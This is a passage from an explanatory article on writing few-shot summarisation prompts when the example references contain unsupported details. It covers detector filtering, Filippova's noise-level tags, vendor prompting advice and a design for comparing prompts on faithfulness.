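These scores aren't comparable with GPT-4's 20.4, because answering yes or no about one claim is much easier than locating every error in a summary. Earlier researchers had also removed ambiguous cases from the test data. AlignScore's low result on CNN/DailyMail is another reason to be cautious about the faithfulness scores that Yuan and Zhang obtained with it.

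At FaithLens's price, checking every reference in XSum's training set once would cost about $17. The result would still need a human check. Suppose a detector judges 80% of clean references and 80% of noisy ones correctly:

| Dataset | Noisy before filtering | Noisy among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| XSum | 76.9% | 45% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 24.6% | 7.5% |

Even after filtering, two of the five examples in an XSum prompt would typically be noisy. But a person looking for five clean examples would have to read only about 9 references that passed the filter, instead of about 22 unfiltered ones. FaithLens's explanations could also help that person find the doubtful phrase in a reference.

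### Labelling noisy examples

Filippova's method keeps the noisy references and tells the model how noisy each one is. She trained a model to describe WikiBio's tables, and began each training input with one of five tags showing which fifth of the data the reference fell in, from cleanest to noisiest. When the trained model described a new table, it always received the tag for the cleanest fifth.

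She assigned the tags in two ways. The first used the share of the reference's distinct words that did not occur in the table. The second compared two models, one given the table and one given only the text so far. A word counted as unsupported if the model without the table gave it a higher probability and the model with the table predicted a different word.

| Training method | BLEU | Rated faithful | Table entries covered |
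|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.0 | 51% | 4.5 |
| Tags from shared words | 36.5 | 76% | 4.3 |
| Tags from comparing models | 36.1 | 66% | 4.5 |

Faithfulness rose by 15 to 25 points while overlap with the noisy references fell by about 5. Training on only the cleanest fifth worked badly: the BLEU score was 31.9, and the output contained much less of the expected content. The model evidently learned something useful from the noisy references once it could distinguish them from clean ones.

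Counting shared words would not transfer well to XSum. In the invented reference about the 34-year-old cyclist, 80% of the distinct words don't occur in the source. The figure is still 71% without the age, severity and city, because most of the new words are paraphrases. Comparing two models allows for paraphrase and counts individual words, so it should be better at finding one added detail.

The equivalent in a prompt would be a note beside each reference, such as "adds two details that are not in the article", and a request for a new summary that adds none. No published test of this seems to exist. An instruction-tuned model could understand the note without special training, but Cheng and colleagues found that models still did worse after seeing a failed solution, even when the prompt labeled it as wrong. Anyone who has found the unsupported details in five references can also delete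 them with little extra work, so labels might be more useful when a program scores a large pool automatically and too few clean examples remain.

### What model developers advise

Developers recommend examples mainly to control the form of an answer. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to the current Claude models, recommends them for format, tone and structure. The examples should be relevant to the task, separated from the instructions with tags, and varied enough that the model doesn't pick up unintended patterns.

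Those criteria don't include faithfulness to a source, and variety doesn't guarantee it. Five articles on different subjects can all have references that add someone's age. Every example then contains the unwanted pattern, and the variety of subjects may even make it look like a general rule.

For tasks with long documents, Anthropic also suggests asking the model to quote the relevant passages before it answers, to focus it on that material. Quoting might also discourage the model from adding unsupported details, since a detail without a matching quotation would be easy to spot.

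Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* similarly describes using examples to regulate format, phrasing and scope, and advises always including clear instructions with them. When the examples are noisy, an instruction to use only the source gives the model some evidence that it should not add unsupported information as the examples do.

Advice on the number of examples has varied. An earlier guide from Anthropic recommended three to five and said more would improve performance. Another version of Google Cloud's guide warns that too many examples can make a model fit its answers too closely to them. Gao and colleagues found less reason to add examples when the references are noisy.

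Elaborate selection methods aren't always worth the effort either. *The Impact of Demonstrations on Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2024) found that they could do worse than using no examples. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Easier to Judge than to Find*, draw random sets of examples and train small models to predict whether a set will work for a given input. Their method was up to 3.4% more accurate than strong selection methods and up to 23 times faster. They tested it only on classification, but someone writing a summarisation prompt can use the same idea by preparing several sets of checked examples and comparing the results.

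### Comparing prompts on the same inputs

Hegselmann and colleagues' test, with no examples, original examples and cleaned ones, can also guide the choice of a prompt. The instruction and the sources to be summarised should be the same throughout. Repeating the comparison with several sets of five would show how much the result depends on particular examples. For each prompt, the results should include:

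- unsupported facts and contradictions, as separate counts
- important facts that the summary leaves out
- overlap with the dataset's references
- length

Counting missing facts is necessary because a model can become more faithful by writing less. Filippova similarly notes that fixed templates produce fluent and faithful sentences with little content. Overlap scores are still worth reporting, but only alongside a faithfulness measure that uses the source.

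With 200 sources, five sets of examples and a zero-shot prompt, this design produces 2,200 summaries. Reading them all at 12 minutes each would take 440 hours, so a detector has to do most of the work. Its mistakes make differences between prompts look smaller:

- Measured difference = true difference × (share of unfaithful summaries caught + share of faithful summaries passed − 1)

If both shares are 80%, a true fall of 20 percentage points in faithfulness appears as a fall of 12. The formula assumes that the detector is equally accurate for every prompt. This may not hold if some prompts lead to more rewording, so people should check a sample of summaries from each prompt without knowing which prompt produced them.

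### When additions are useful

A strict rule against additions can make summaries less helpful. A news reader may need to know who a politician is, and a patient may need advice that the hospital notes don't state. In the example where Llama 2 added a metformin dose, Hegselmann and colleagues consider all but one of the marked additions reasonable advice of the kind patient summaries often contain.

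An allowance for general advice can cover telling patients to take medicines as prescribed, because that advice doesn't depend on a missing fact about the patient. It shouldn't cover the metformin dose, which may suit many patients but has no support in this patient's note.

An instruction can allow general explanations while forbidding unsupported details about the specific person or event, and the examples should follow the same rule. If readers need such details, the prompt should include a source that contains them. For instance, if the prompt includes the patient's current medication list, the model can copy the dose instead of guessing it.
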